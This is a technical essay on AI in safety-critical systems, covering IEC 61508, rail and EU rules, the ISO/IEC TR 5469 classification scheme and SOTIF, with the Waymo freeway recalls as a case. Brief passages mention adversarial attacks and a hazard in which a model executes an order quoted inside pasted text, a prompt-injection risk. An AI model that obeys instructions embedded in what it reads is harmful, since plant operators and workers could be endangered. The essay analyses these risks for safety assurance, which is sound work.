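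The entry's wording is narrower than either reading. The software architecture table lists "Artificial intelligence – fault correction" among ways to keep a system running after something has gone wrong. Nearby entries include graceful degradation, which sacrifices less important functions to preserve critical ones, and dynamic reconfiguration, which moves work from failed units to healthy ones and has the same grades as the AI entry.

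The description in Part 7 supports the narrow reading. It covers forecasting and correcting faults, maintenance, and supervisory actions. A note refers to a warning, given for error-correcting codes, that a safety-related system should normally discard faulty data rather than try to repair it, because only some errors can be repaired properly. That warning applies to any automatic repair, with or without AI.

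Another row, for the "safety bag", suggests that the drafters had no objection to AI as such. A safety bag is an independent computer that monitors the main one and keeps it from doing anything unsafe. IEC recommended it from SIL 2 upwards, and the Bureau of Indian Standards' text cites only one publication for it, the 1986 conference paper *Using AI Techniques to Improve Software Safety*.

The broad reading also has some support. According to Part 7, AI fault correction aims to react to possible hazards "in a very flexible way", which could describe a safety function. One could also argue that if IEC advises against letting AI repair a safety system, it would hardly accept AI as the safety system. But the two jobs carry different risks. A repair mechanism alters an already faulty system in ways its designers may not have foreseen, whereas a trained network with fixed parameters performs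 the same calculation on every demand.

On balance, the text grades AI for fault correction but not for performing the safety function. A network that decides when to trip the reactor would therefore avoid one NR, but would still be subject to all the other rows, including static analysis and limits on the size of software modules. The IET's *The Application of Artificial Intelligence in Functional Safety* (2024) describes the methods used to build AI as very different from those in conventional safety standards, and concludes that developers will need alternative safety arguments. Myklebust, Lundteigen and Flehmig (2024), in *AI and Functional safety*, call IEC 61508 "somewhat outdated" on AI and suggest a safety case, which is a structured argument from evidence that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. They expect AI inside a safety function only in rare cases. Even under the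 narrow reading, then, a developer still needs a safety argument, though a different one. The third edition of IEC 61508 will handle AI differently.

### The remark about diverse channels

Part 7 also contains a favourable sentence, which states that AI can support supervisory actions very efficiently "in diverse channels of a system", meaning channels that do the same job by different methods. Analog Devices quotes it as a sign of hope for AI in functional safety but leaves out the reason given in the rest of the sentence, that "the rules might be derived directly from the specifications and checked against these".

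That reason fits the AI of the 1980s. The entry cites publications from 1986 and 1989, one of them a textbook on expert systems, which reason from rules written by people. An engineer could compare such rules with the specification one at a time. *Functional Safety and Oracular Subsystems* (Ladkin, 2024) notes that "AI" in this context now means systems based on machine learning, and how to verify them in safety-critical use is an open question. A conversational model supervising one channel of the reactor's protection has no such rules to compare with the specification. It may still be useful there, but the sentence in Part 7 is not evidence that it is.

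### The rail rule

EN 50716, the 2023 successor to the rail software standard EN 50128, has a similar row with a broader title, "Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning", which doesn't mention fault correction. The standard gives no recommendation at basic integrity, the grade below SIL 1, and is restrictive from SIL 1 up.

A draft amendment from April 2026, which iTeh's *Railway Applications* reproduces in part, would clarify what the row covers without relaxing it. The architecture table would apply to functions that run in the operating railway, but not directly to support tools or the production of source code. A learned model that performed a safety function on a train would therefore fall within the row, so the dispute over the IEC entry would not arise in rail. An AI tool that helped write the train's software would come under the separate rules for tools.

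The draft also explains why the restriction stays. It describes four problems that nobody can yet be confident of solving with existing techniques or those under development:

- making the training data complete and accurate enough
- verifying trained software whose structure engineers cannot analyse
- confirming that the model has learned the right function
- guarding against adversarial attacks, including small deviations in the input, and against the model's lack of causal understanding

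### How well the reasons hold up

Practitioners defend the restriction mainly by citing simplicity, predictability and analysability. These correspond to properties in the annex on evidence, and some apply more to certain kinds of AI than to others.

Analog Devices calls excessive complexity one of the main objections to AI. Its post cites the computer scientist C. A. R. Hoare's remark that a design can be so simple that it obviously has no deficiencies, or so complicated that it has no obvious ones. This is a strong reason not to put a language model with billions of parameters in the reactor trip, since comparing a pressure with a limit takes one line of code. The argument is weak against learning in general, because a straight line fitted to past measurements has only two learned numbers, while the conventional system that Bishop analysed had 200,000 lines of code. It also doesn't help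 with tasks for which no simple program exists. Nobody has written a short set of rules that recognises a person in a camera image, so the realistic alternative to a learned detector may be no detector, or a cruder device such as a fence.

One meaning of predictability is repeatability, or getting the same output from the same input. A network with fixed parameters can be made repeatable, and so can most language models if the user controls the computer and turns off random word selection. Analog Devices illustrates the objection with a learning algorithm that might have to crash a car into a tree 50,000 times before learning to avoid it. This example concerns training, which a manufacturer can finish before the product goes on sale.

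The other meaning is foreseeability, or knowing in advance what the component will do with an untried input, and the objection is stronger in this sense. An engineer who has read the one-line trip knows what it will do at 3,001 kPa, but someone who has tested a language model on a thousand phrasings of an order has no comparable assurance about the next one. Lundteigen adds that AI may behave unexpectedly if its training data were incomplete or its performance degrades over time. Fixing the parameters prevents the model from changing, but the plant around it can still change, and a new sensor or raw material can produce inputs outside the range the model was trained on.

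Analysability is the best supported of the three reasons. Static analysis is highly recommended from SIL 2, and Lundteigen points out that engineers cannot review the code of a trained system as they would review a conventional program. A reviewer who has the model's parameters can inspect every number but cannot tell from them what the model will do, so the draft rail amendment is slightly inaccurate in attributing the problem to a structure that is not visible. If a supplier hosts the model, the plant does not have the parameters. This reason also depends on the model's size and design, since a reviewer can read a small decision tree in full and mathematicians can prove some properties of small networks.

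These reasons justify restricting components that are too large or opaque to check, which includes today's conversational models but not all learned components. IEC's treatment of the C programming language is a better pattern than a single table row for all of AI. It gives unrestricted C a poor grade and gives a good one to a version restricted enough for engineers to analyse.

### Safety gains that a restriction can forgo

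Restricting a technique can also lead to deaths if the technique would have prevented accidents that nothing else prevents. Kindermann (2025), in *ISO and IEC Technical Specifications on Functional Safety and AI*, a message to a mailing list for safety engineers, describes how the burden of proof might reverse. Kindermann is head of functional safety at Pepperl+Fuchs, a German maker of industrial sensors. If he had to defend using AI in a safety function today, he writes, people would ask why he had taken the risk. At some point he might instead have to defend not using AI that would have prevented an accident. Some of his colleagues think this will never happen, and others think it already has for simpler applications with fewer kinds of input.

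Other practitioners who support the restriction concede part of this. Lundteigen accepts that training can prepare a system for more situations than its designers first encountered. Analog Devices expects the benefits may become great enough that the guidance has to change.

The objection is most convincing where AI adds protection that did not exist before. *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe's Workers* (Ståhl and Romani, 2026) gives the hypothetical example of a forklift whose AI system detects an imminent collision and applies the emergency brake. Suppose, with invented figures, that drivers alone brake in time for 90 of every 100 people who step into their path, and that the AI brake catches 80 percent of the remaining cases. The AI brake would then reduce collisions from ten to two, even though a system that misses one case in five does not reach even SIL 1.

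The gain depends on whether the drivers come to rely on the system. If they do, and brake in time for only 50 people, the system has to handle 50 cases and misses ten, so the site is no safer than before. In Ståhl and Romani's story, the system fails to recognise a colleague who steps out from behind some boxes, gives the driver no warning, and leaves no record that anyone could use to establish the cause.

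The objection is weak for the reactor's pressure trip, because a conventional program already does the job and a learned replacement would have to improve on it. Under IEC 61508, the forklift's owner can still fit the AI brake as an extra measure without claiming a SIL for it, provided that it cannot disable the ordinary brakes and that sudden false stops do not create a new hazard. Kindermann reports a view that risk reduction below SIL 1 needs only light regulation. He replies that people who feed data into a system and are pleased when it behaves well should still have to show managed requirements, controlled versions and solid proof that the concept is valid.

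### What EU law adds

European law applies to a protective device even if its maker claims no SIL. The Machinery Regulation treats software that performs a safety function as a safety component. If a safety component's behaviour is fully or partially "self-evolving" through machine learning, its manufacturer must have an outside body assess it, whereas the makers of much other machinery may assess their own products. It is debatable whether "self-evolving" covers a model whose parameters the manufacturer fixes before sale.

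The AI Act classes an AI system as high-risk if it is a safety component of certain regulated products and the product needs an outside assessment. The duties of providers of high-risk systems include risk management, data quality, record-keeping and human oversight. These rules do not ban any technique or tie one to a SIL.

Legislators rearranged the two laws in the summer of 2026. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the high-risk rules and took machinery out of their direct reach. Under the enacted text, which *What the Omnibus changed outside the AI Act* reproduces, the European Commission must write matching AI requirements into the Machinery Regulation. The EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026), from a French body concerned with occupational risks, and KAN's *Digital Omnibus on AI*, from a German one, give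 the main dates. In December 2026 all of them are still ahead:

| Date | What starts to apply |
|---|---|
| 20 January 2027 | Machinery Regulation, in place of the Machinery Directive of 2006 |
| 2 December 2027 | AI Act's high-risk rules for listed uses, including safety components in the supply of water, gas, heating and electricity |
| 2 August 2028 | AI Act's high-risk rules for AI in other regulated products, and the latest date for the new AI requirements for machinery |

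Until the Commission acts, manufacturers of AI machinery may rely on standards adopted under the AI Act to show compliance. Ståhl and Romani call this a two-year limbo and object that standards cannot create protections that the legislation does not guarantee. The delay is one year when measured against the AI Act's original timetable, under which every rule would have applied by 2 August 2027. EUROGIP notes that the Machinery Regulation's general safety requirements will also apply throughout. But standards are a weak stopgap, since their late preparation is one of the Omnibus's stated reasons for postponing the rules.

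The Omnibus also narrows the AI Act's definition of a safety component. According to its recitals, an AI system fulfils a safety function if its provider intends it to prevent or mitigate risks to health, safety or property. Systems intended only for user assistance, convenience, automation or better performance do not count. The forklift's emergency brake clearly meets this definition. Ståhl and Romani fear that any further narrowing could exclude such systems.

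The more immediate difficulty for conversational models is that the provider's intention decides whether a model has a safety function. If a supplier sold the mixing tank's text interface purely as user assistance, it would have no safety function by this test. But if the plant then let the interface change the shutdown temperature, the model would inherit the shutdown's integrity level.

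## How ISO and IEC classify AI by technology and by use

ISO/IEC's *Artificial Intelligence* (2024), the technical report known as TR 5469, classifies AI by its relation to a safety function and by how far known methods can assure it. This is an alternative to relying on the supplier's intention, which is a weak guide to how a component can affect a shutdown system. The scheme is only an example, and a technical report cannot set requirements, so developers don't have to follow it. However, the drafts of the next edition of IEC 61508 adopt its technology classes.

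### Usage levels

The usage level describes how an AI technology bears on a safety function. The definitions below follow TR 5469, with examples mostly from the reactor:

| Level | Position of the AI | Example |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | Inside the safety-related system, where it can make the system's decisions automatically | A network that trips the reactor |
| A2 | Inside the safety-related system, but unable to make those decisions automatically | A model that looks for wear in the trip's pressure transmitter |
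| B1 | Used only during development, for a function that can decide automatically | A tool that writes the trip program |
| B2 | Used only during development, for a function that cannot decide automatically | A tool that writes the program for a diagnostic display |
| C | Outside the safety function, but able to affect it indirectly | A supervisor whose decisions make the trip act more or less often |
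| D | Outside the safety function and unable to affect it, because of segregation and control of its behaviour | A planning model on an isolated computer |

Some boundaries depend on the application. ISO/IEC note that a diagnostic function's grade can change with how heavily safety relies on the diagnosis. Level C also includes AI that adds protection beyond what the risk target requires, such as a forklift's AI brake for which the owner claims no SIL.

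A system does not qualify for level D just because it cannot change the shutdown settings. If the mixing tank's text interface can change the production temperature but not the shutdown temperature, it still belongs in level C. A misread order can heat the tank to the shutdown limit, and every extra demand on the shutdown is another chance for it to fail.

### Technology classes

The technology class describes how far engineers know how to assure the AI:

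- Class I: developers can build and review it using existing functional safety standards. An example is a linear formula whose coefficients an engineer chose.
- Class II: existing standards cover only part of the work, but developers can identify further requirements and methods that achieve the necessary risk reduction. A network trained to find people in the view of one fixed camera may qualify.
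- Class III: existing standards are not enough, and no known methods fill the gap. An example would be a network that controls a process after training on data that nobody can relate to the plant's hazards.

The definitions do not mention size or accuracy, so a component can move from class III to class II without changing if someone discovers a way to assure it. The class also depends on the component's function, because class II requires methods that achieve the *necessary* risk reduction. The same camera network could be in class II for a function that must prevent nine accidents in ten, and in class III for one that must prevent 999 in a thousand.

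Combining the two axes gives fewer outcomes than the number of grades suggests:

| Usage level | Class I | Class II | Class III |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1, A2, B1, B2 and C | Apply existing standards | Apply existing concepts of risk reduction, plus requirements suited to the usage level | No adequate methods known in 2024 |
| D | Apply existing concepts | Apply existing concepts | Apply existing concepts |

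The scheme also limits learning to the development phase for levels A1 to C. At level D, the AI may continue learning in operation, since it cannot affect the safety function. ISO/IEC explain that continued learning is risky because the component's behaviour gradually moves away from what engineers tested. Developers can still retrain a model offline, but they have to treat the result as a modification and repeat the relevant checks. The guidance suggests agreeing a protocol for such changes in advance.

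The table contains no SILs. It indicates whether a route to assurance exists, but not how dependable a component can become by following it.

### Several classes in one product

A system built on a neural network has several layers, and each can have its own class. The hardware at the bottom executes machine code. The next layers are libraries of common calculations, then the compilers and frameworks that prepare the network to run, and then the trained model. Another program at the top may connect several models.

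A C++ library that multiplies matrices, for example, can be in class I because its specification is exact and engineers can apply a coding standard, review the source and run static analysis. The specification requires the output to equal the product of the inputs to within a stated rounding error. A model that calls the library millions of times may still be in class II or III.

ISO/IEC compare a model without its parameters to a compiler or a library, because it contains little knowledge of the application. The parameters hold most of that knowledge, and how people obtain and check them largely determines the model's class. If an engineer sets them by hand, the ordinary safety life cycle applies. If an algorithm learns them and engineers then analyse and verify the result, the model can also count as class I. The parameters of neural networks are often too complex for engineers to analyse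 and verify.

An annex to TR 5469 reviews the technique tables of IEC 61508-3 and finds the same division. Coding standards and language subsets suit the libraries but are very difficult to apply to models. For a model, a limit on module size becomes a limit on the number of nodes, connections or layers. Formal proof is feasible for parts of the code but hardly for a whole AI application.

The annex also separates training software from the software that runs the finished model. A developer can train a network in TensorFlow, a general framework, then use TensorRT, a certified tool, to convert it into a form that runs in the product. The tool's certification supports a claim that the conversion is correct, but it is not evidence that the network learned to recognise the right things. A supplier could therefore truthfully advertise certified software that runs an unassured model, much as sellers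 once advertised "a SIL 3 pump".

### From desired properties to acceptance criteria

ISO/IEC propose a "three-stage realization principle" for components that existing standards do not fully cover. The stages are acquiring data, inducing knowledge from the data and from human expertise, and processing new inputs to produce outputs. In machine learning, the second stage includes training and the third is the use of the trained model. The principle is mainly meant to add the data to what engineers examine, and is not a development life cycle.

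At each stage, developers choose desirable properties, relate them to more specific topics, and select methods that address those topics. From the methods they derive acceptance criteria, which may include numerical thresholds. For a camera that stops a machine when someone approaches, part of the result might be:

| Stage | Desired property | Method | Acceptance criterion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data acquisition | Data cover the hazardous situations | Combine attributes such as lighting, clothing and posture, and count the images | Every pair of attribute values appears in the test images |
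| Knowledge induction | The network has not just memorised its examples | Test on images that a separate team collected | The miss rate stays within a stated margin of the training result |
| Processing | Small changes in the image do not hide a person | Add noise, blur and shifts | The network misses nobody within the stated range of changes |

The properties, methods and criteria in this table are illustrative, although the techniques come from TR 5469. Developers still have to fit the criteria into an argument that the remaining risk is acceptable. That argument uses rules that apply to any technology, such as reducing risk to as low as reasonably practicable, or making a new system at least as good overall as the one it replaces.

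This last step is the weakest, because covering every pair of lighting and posture makes a dangerous gap less likely but does not establish a failure probability of 0.002. ISO/IEC advise developers to consider the intended risk reduction when deciding how much test data to collect, and warn that better accuracy alone does not generally ensure the required safety properties.

### Four components classified

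An engineer can classify a component by naming the hazardous event and its safety function, tracing how the component could affect that function, and then asking which methods could assure each of the component's elements.

**A small regression model.** Suppose engineers want to check the pressure transmitter on a vessel of boiling water. They fit the formula

ln *p* = *A* − *B*/*T*

to past measurements, where *p* is pressure and *T* is absolute temperature. If a mismatch only alerts maintenance staff, the model is at level A2. It would be at A1 if its estimate could trip the plant.

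The algorithm has learned only two numbers, and one of them, *B*, can be checked against physics. It should roughly equal the latent heat of vaporisation divided by the gas constant, which for water near 100 °C is 40,700 / 8.314, or about 4,900 kelvin. A fitted value of 3,000 would point to bad data. ISO/IEC reason that a model with a known scientific basis can be transparent and complete enough to show that it meets functional safety requirements. This model can therefore be in class I, as long as its specification excludes conditions in which the formula fails, such as air mixed with the steam.

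A vision network that detects people is at level A1 if it automatically stops a machine when someone comes too close. ISO/IEC also assign A1 to a camera network in their example of a car with a separate protection layer. The libraries the network runs on can be in class I, but the trained model cannot be unless engineers can completely explain its behaviour.

Class II is plausible because the camera's position, the working area and the dangerous distance all have definite limits. Developers can collect data for each hazard and test the variations. If those methods can't support the risk reduction the machine needs, the network is in class III for that job. The owner could instead move the network to level C by using a conventional sensor to stop the machine and the network to slow it early.

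A conversational model in a car's cabin assistant, which chooses music and finds restaurants, could be at level D. A hypervisor, which keeps several systems apart on one computer, can stop the assistant from interfering with the braking software. The technology class makes no difference at level D.

The definition requires the designer to control the assistant's behaviour as well as ensure separation on the computer. If a driver asks about a red brake warning and the assistant replies that it is safe to continue, the driver may crash even though the hypervisor works correctly. An assistant that explains warnings therefore belongs at least in level C.

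If the same model issues plant commands that can change production targets, it is at level C, like Alhazmi's supervisor. If it can rewrite the shutdown limits or bypass the trip, the safety function depends on it, and A1 is the prudent grade. Using it to write the trip program would be B1.

Level C can have a measurable cost. In the earlier reactor example, with cooling losses 0.05 times a year and a relief valve that fails once in 100 demands, the trip could fail with a probability of 0.002. If the model can also cause overpressure, the minimum rate for ordinary control equipment adds 0.088 causes a year, for a total of 0.138. The trip may then fail with a probability of at most

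0.000001 / (0.138 × 0.01) ≈ 0.0007,

which moves it from SIL 2 to SIL 3.

Cautious engineers might instead assume that the model drives the pressure past the limit every day, which would put the trip in high-demand use. If operators stop the plant the first time the relief valve has to open, the trip is allowed 0.000001 / 0.01 = 0.0001 dangerous failures a year, or about 1.1 × 10⁻⁸ an hour, which is at the strict end of SIL 3. Such a trip would be expensive, but the engineers would no longer have to assume anything about how good the model is.

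The classification table has no entry for a design like this. On a strict reading, it offers no adequate methods for a class III component at level C, even if the protection can handle the component's worst behaviour. This reading is too pessimistic when engineers can bound the worst case, but it is a reasonable warning when they rely on an untested guess about how often the model will cause trouble.

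### Class II or class III for a conversational model

ISO and IEC consider deep learning models more likely to be in class II or III than in class I. Whether a model is in class II or III depends on which properties the application needs and whether known methods can provide them.

The first reason to place a conversational model in class III is its data. Under TR 5469, developers should show that their data include every safety-relevant scenario from the hazard analysis, cover reasonable variations of each, and are large and diverse enough. Results should also remain stable when an input changes in ways a person would consider unimportant. A plant that buys a conversational model usually cannot inspect the model's training data. It can collect its own test orders, but nobody can list every reasonable way to phrase an order.

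Mitigations are also hard to separate in a trained model. In a conventional program, engineers can usually test the measure against overpressure separately from the measure against overfilling, but training a model to refuse one dangerous command may change how it handles another. Even if the supplier of a hosted model trains its replacement offline, as the scheme requires, the plant's evidence still covers only the old version.

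The case for class II is stronger when the system has a narrow task. The interface in *Beyond touch-based human-machine interface* picked one of three predefined tools. Developers could freeze the model, restrict its output to those tools and to permitted values, and test it on orders from its intended users. Its task would then resemble classification, with a short list of possible errors. Known methods may be enough if the system needs only a modest reduction in those errors.

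ISO/IEC describe a redesign that stops the model from influencing a risk as effectively a conversion to usage level C. A hard external limit on temperature can justify that change. A designer should not also count the limit as evidence that the model is in technology class II, because the limit would work equally well with a worse model.

On present evidence, a hosted general model with open-ended input belongs in class III if it makes the decisions of a safety function. A fixed version with a closed set of outputs, used at level C, could defensibly be placed in class II. Control over versions, documented data for each hazard, and evidence that the model's answers are stable would strengthen the case for class II. A method that made the model's behaviour completely understandable could in theory move it to class I. Higher accuracy would help only indirectly, by leaving fewer errors for the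 other methods to handle.

The scheme does not specify how much evidence is enough. The developer has to choose the properties and thresholds, and two competent assessors could assign the same model to different classes.

### The third edition of IEC 61508

The third edition would give these classes a place in the main standard. The 2025 drafts of its parts treat them differently:

| Class | Draft of Part 1, general requirements | Draft of Part 3, software |
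|---|---|---|
| I | Applies | Applies |
| II | Applies, together with the additional requirements of ISO/IEC TS 22440 | Applies, with a note referring to TR 5469 and TS 22440 |
| III | Not among the software it covers | Applies, with the same note |

In IEC's draft of Part 1, class III appears only in a note that the SIL concept can apply to the hardware that runs software of any class. Applying it to the hardware does not give the software a SIL.

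IEC's draft of Part 3 lists classes II and III in a single scope item. Taken literally, this would extend the software requirements to AI for which, by TR 5469's definition, no adequate methods are known. The foreword limits all AI requirements to references to external guidance, so the draft contains no special method for class III.

The difference looks more like poor coordination than a decision to admit class III. The two drafts even give different clause numbers for the class definitions introduced in IEC's draft of Part 4. Part 3 is meant to be used only with Part 1, so Part 1's narrower scope is the safer guide. IEC may have removed the discrepancy from the final text.

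IEC closed voting on Parts 1 and 2 on 13 November 2026, but its catalogue still listed Part 1 as in development in the middle of that month. According to IEC's project record, the final text of Part 3 had entered formal approval on 1 June. Until IEC publishes the new edition, developers have to work with the 2010 edition and its entry on AI for fault correction, which TR 5469 describes as under review.

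The draft's route for class II depends on TS 22440. As a technical specification, TS 22440 can contain requirements, unlike TR 5469. A joint working group of AI specialists and functional safety specialists is writing it. ISO/IEC's *New Work Item Proposal* describes Part 2 as guidance on properties, risk factors, processes, techniques and architectures. It covers three situations:

- AI works within a safety function.
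- A conventional safety function protects a system that uses AI.
- Developers use AI to design, develop or verify a safety function.

The guidance will apply to all types of AI, with more detail on machine learning, and will cover how security threats can affect safety. Part 3 will contain examples. Its project entry, ISO/IEC's *Artificial Intelligence*, lists 10 April 2026 as the end of a voting and comment period, a committee stage well before publication. If the third edition appears before the specification is complete, developers of class II components will be allowed to use a route whose requirements are not yet available.

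### A scheme that estimates an attainable SIL

Neither TR 5469 nor the drafts convert a technology class into a SIL. A group of developers and safety specialists attempted this in 2024 with a scheme for AI in machinery. A user rates how far a system fulfils 44 requirements on topics including verification, data quality, explainability, the AI method and the number of independent channels. A small neural network compares the ratings with four reference profiles: SIL 1, SIL 2, SIL 3 and unsuitable for safety-critical use.

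The designers set the profiles by judgement. For SIL 3, an expert system that explains its results receives the full value of 1.0, a simple deterministic neural network with explanations receives 0.4, and deep learning receives zero. The ideal architecture has three channels. The network stores the experts' ratings as weights instead of learning from accidents or failure records. This keeps its results traceable, but it also means the network cannot correct a mistaken rating.

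The program compares profiles in two ways. It calculates the distance between the user's answers and each profile, and it also gives each profile a score:

score = Σ *wᵢxᵢ* / (1 + |*wᵢxᵢ*|)

Here *xᵢ* is the user's rating for requirement *i*, and *wᵢ* combines the profile's rating with the importance of the requirement. A clear result needs both calculations to agree. The designers tried four examples:

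| System entered | Nearest profile | Highest-scoring profile |
|---|---|---|
| Rule-based algorithm in two channels | SIL 3 | SIL 3 |
| Simple deterministic network with explanations | SIL 2 | SIL 2 |
| Deep learning with some explanation and hazard analysis | SIL 1 | Unsuitable |
| Deep learning without explanations | Unsuitable | Unsuitable |

The second example shows a serious weakness. The simple network matched SIL 2 although it completely failed the requirement for hazard and risk analysis. Without that analysis, nobody knows which SIL the function needs or whether the system addresses the right danger. The formula adds the requirements together, so meeting other requirements can compensate for the missing analysis. With the published settings, one requirement can contribute at most about 0.09 to a score, while a perfect match with the "unsuitable" profile scores 2.84.

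IEC 61508 does not allow such trade-offs between its separate requirements. TR 5469 is also stricter, since a component with no adequate assurance methods stays in class III however many channels surround it. But the scheme includes architecture, which the TR 5469 table omits, and it shows users which requirements they have missed. Its designers acknowledge that a small group chose the ratings and that they built the model mainly for neural networks. The scheme is more useful for listing gaps for an assessor to examine than for determining a SIL.

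## Harm from a system that works as designed

Technology classes and integrity levels depend on a specification of what a component has to do. They help engineers decide how far to trust the component to meet that specification, but they don't help if the specification is wrong or doesn't cover a situation that arises.

If a programmer mistypes the reactor trip's limit of 3,000 kPa, the trip has failed because it does not meet its specification. Now suppose the trip is correctly set to act at 3,000 kPa, but corrosion has weakened the vessel and it bursts at 2,800. The trip has not failed, because its specification set the limit for a sound vessel. Operators might also clean the reactor with a solvent that the hazard analysis never considered, causing toxic vapour to leak out at a pressure far below the limit, which is an event that no specification covers.

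A reviewer who compares the program with its specification can find the mistyped number. The same reviewer would approve the trips on the corroded vessel and the reactor full of solvent, at any integrity level and with any amount of code coverage. Finding those problems requires someone to inspect the vessel or think of the solvent.

### Functional insufficiencies and what triggers them

The car industry has a separate standard for this problem, ISO 21448. ISO (2022) explains there that ISO 26262 takes the intended function to be safe and deals with faults that make the car deviate from it. A car that relies on sensors and complex algorithms to understand its surroundings can behave dangerously with no such fault. ISO 21448 therefore covers the "safety of the intended functionality", or SOTIF, which is the absence of unreasonable risk from two kinds of shortcoming:

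- An insufficiency of specification is a gap or error in what the developers asked for. For example, the specification may leave out an uncommon road sign, so the car cannot respond to it.
- A performance insufficiency is a technical limit, such as a camera that cannot see far enough.

Either kind of insufficiency can have no effect for years until a triggering condition activates it. In ISO's example, an emergency braking system mistakes a road sign for a vehicle ahead and brakes on a highway. The insufficiency is the system's poor recognition, and the triggering condition is whatever makes the sign look like a vehicle. The braking causes harm only if someone is in a position to be hurt, such as a driver close behind who cannot stop.

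ISO concedes that these shortcomings could be called systematic faults, but the standard separates them because they need different countermeasures. It excludes airbags and stability control, for which engineers already have trusted methods.

Foreseeable misuse is also in scope. Direct misuse can trigger the dangerous behaviour, as when a driver turns on a highway function in a city and the car ignores a stop sign. Indirect misuse makes the consequences worse, as when a driver who should be supervising the car falls asleep. ISO notes that misuse can come from overconfidence in the system. An operator who has seen the mixing tank's text interface handle 200 orders correctly may stop checking the values it sets, so better accuracy can increase indirect misuse. Deliberate abuse and cyberattacks are out of scope, which would exclude tricking a language model into breaking its rules.

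### Known and unknown scenarios

Patel, Jung and Khatun (2025), in *A Systematic Literature Review on Safety of the Intended Functionality*, set out the four areas into which ISO 21448 sorts driving scenarios. The same sorting works for the mixing tank, with invented examples:

| Area | Scenario | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Known, not hazardous | An order to heat the tank from 40 to 50 °C |
| 2 | Known, hazardous | An order to switch the heater on at 92 °C |
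| 3 | Unknown, hazardous | An operator pastes in an old shift note, and the model carries out an order quoted in it |
| 4 | Unknown, not hazardous | An operator uses slang that nobody tested, and the model understands it |

The examples for areas 3 and 4 are not strictly unknown scenarios, since writing a scenario down makes it known. The aim is to reduce the risk in areas 2 and 3. Developers can redesign the system or restrict its use to deal with a known hazardous scenario, but they have to discover an unknown one first.

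*Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (Betschinske, Schrimpf et al., 2025) describes the standard's procedure. Developers specify the function, identify its hazards, and set aside any dangerous behaviour whose hazards are all generally controllable or harmless. For the rest, they set an acceptance criterion, then search for insufficiencies and triggering conditions. If they find a problem, they change the design and start again. Otherwise they test the known scenarios, look for unknown ones through exploratory driving and long fleet tests, and argue that the remaining risk is acceptable. After release, they monitor the cars in use.

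The standard's own example of an acceptance criterion concerns needless emergency braking. This must happen no more often than human drivers cause rear-end collisions. If *M* is the distance that all vehicles travel in a year and *A* is the number of rear-end collisions, the average distance between collisions is

*B* = *M* / *A*.

With invented figures of 600 billion kilometres and 300,000 collisions, *B* is 2 million kilometres. A safety factor of two would allow one needless braking every 4 million kilometres. Betschinske and colleagues point out that this benchmark is strict in that most needless braking does not cause a collision. It also ignores the collisions that the system fails to prevent, which makes it too lenient in that respect.

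A chemical plant can use this procedure but cannot claim compliance with ISO 21448, because the standard applies only to series-production road vehicles. A committee draft, ISO's *Earth moving machinery — Safety of the intended functionality*, would extend the idea to diggers and similar machines. ISO 21448 is also under revision, and work on the new draft began on 3 July 2026, according to ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality*.

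### Waymo and the closed freeway lanes

On 11 November 2026, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred the driverless taxis of Waymo, an Alphabet company, from the state's freeways. Three cars had entered an active construction closure on US Route 101, according to Technopolis News' *California orders Waymo to halt freeway rides nationwide* (2026), and there had been a separate incident involving highway patrol vehicles. The department called the cars' freeway operation "an imminent hazard to public safety", Potter reports in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*. Waymo then stopped freeway rides in its other markets too.

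Later that month Waymo filed two recalls. According to The Machine Record's *Waymo filed two NHTSA software recalls covering its robotaxis*, the company explained that a car may, in unusual circumstances, enter a closed freeway lane and keep driving in it. Waymo reported no collisions or injuries from the problem and was still developing a remedy.

An outsider cannot tell from this which kind of cause was responsible. If Waymo's specification didn't cover such closures, the cause was an insufficiency of specification. If it did cover them but the software could not recognise the cones and signs, the cause was a performance insufficiency. A coding error would be an ordinary fault under ISO 26262. Any of the three could put the car in the closed lane, but each needs a different repair.

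By November, driving into roadworks was a known hazard, so "unusual circumstances" can describe only the details of the incident. Waymo had recalled more than 3,800 cars in June after its cars entered highway construction zones at least 13 times, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *Waymo pulls nearly 3,900 robotaxis* (2026). Technopolis News adds that the state had already restricted the service once and that corrective steps had followed similar incidents on 18 May.

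"Roadworks" is a category, and crews can arrange cones, signs and trucks in countless ways. A correction that handles every recorded entry may still miss the next layout. A hazard can therefore be in area 2 as a category while many of its particular forms are still in area 3, and a developer who marks the category as resolved has not dealt with those forms.

### Why a conversational model has no complete specification

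The categories are much wider for a conversational model, and often nobody has decided what the correct response would be. The Bureau of Indian Standards' edition of TR 5469 describes three obstacles to verifying learned components. It addresses machine learning in general, but all three obstacles are worse for conversational models.

A trained system has no specification beforehand, because the choice of training data and the formula that training minimises take the place of written requirements. This is awkward but manageable for a camera that detects people. Two reviewers will usually agree on whether a picture shows a person, and their agreement provides a test oracle, a source of information for deciding whether a test has passed.

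*Beyond touch-based human-machine interface* includes the order "Please decrease the temperature by 20 % in machine 1". If the machine is at 50 °C, a 20 % decrease in Celsius brings it to 40 °C. In a plant that works in Fahrenheit, the same order takes the machine from 122 °F to 97.6 °F, or about 36 °C. On the Kelvin scale, the result is about −15 °C. All three calculations are correct, so unless someone has written down which scale applies, a tester has no basis for calling 36 °C a failure, even if it ruins the batch.

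Engineers could handle that case with one line in the system prompt, but only if they thought of it first. The next order might be to make the mixture "a bit less thick", or to restart the mixer "if it's safe". The supplier cannot cover such orders either, because it trained the model without knowing about the tank.

The second obstacle is that behaviours are hard to separate, which was also an argument for class III. If engineers add twenty safety measures to a conventional program one after another, they need about twenty sets of tests. In a trained model, each new measure may disturb the earlier ones, and repeating every earlier set after each addition takes 1 + 2 + … + 20 = 210 sets. Changes to a system prompt raise the same difficulty, because the model processes all its instructions together.

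The third is limited test coverage, which is much worse when the input space is open. A pressure reading stored in 12 bits has 4,096 possible values, and two such readings have about 16.8 million combinations. A computer running a thousand tests a second could cover them all in under five hours. A twenty-word message drawn from a vocabulary of a thousand words has 10⁶⁰ possible forms. Most are nonsense, but nobody can list all the meaningful ones for testing.

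Testers of ordinary software rarely need to try every input, even when the input space is large, because the structure of the program partly matches the structure of the problem and one test can stand for many. TR 5469 notes that most data-driven AI lacks this correspondence, which is why success on some phrasings gives little assurance about others.

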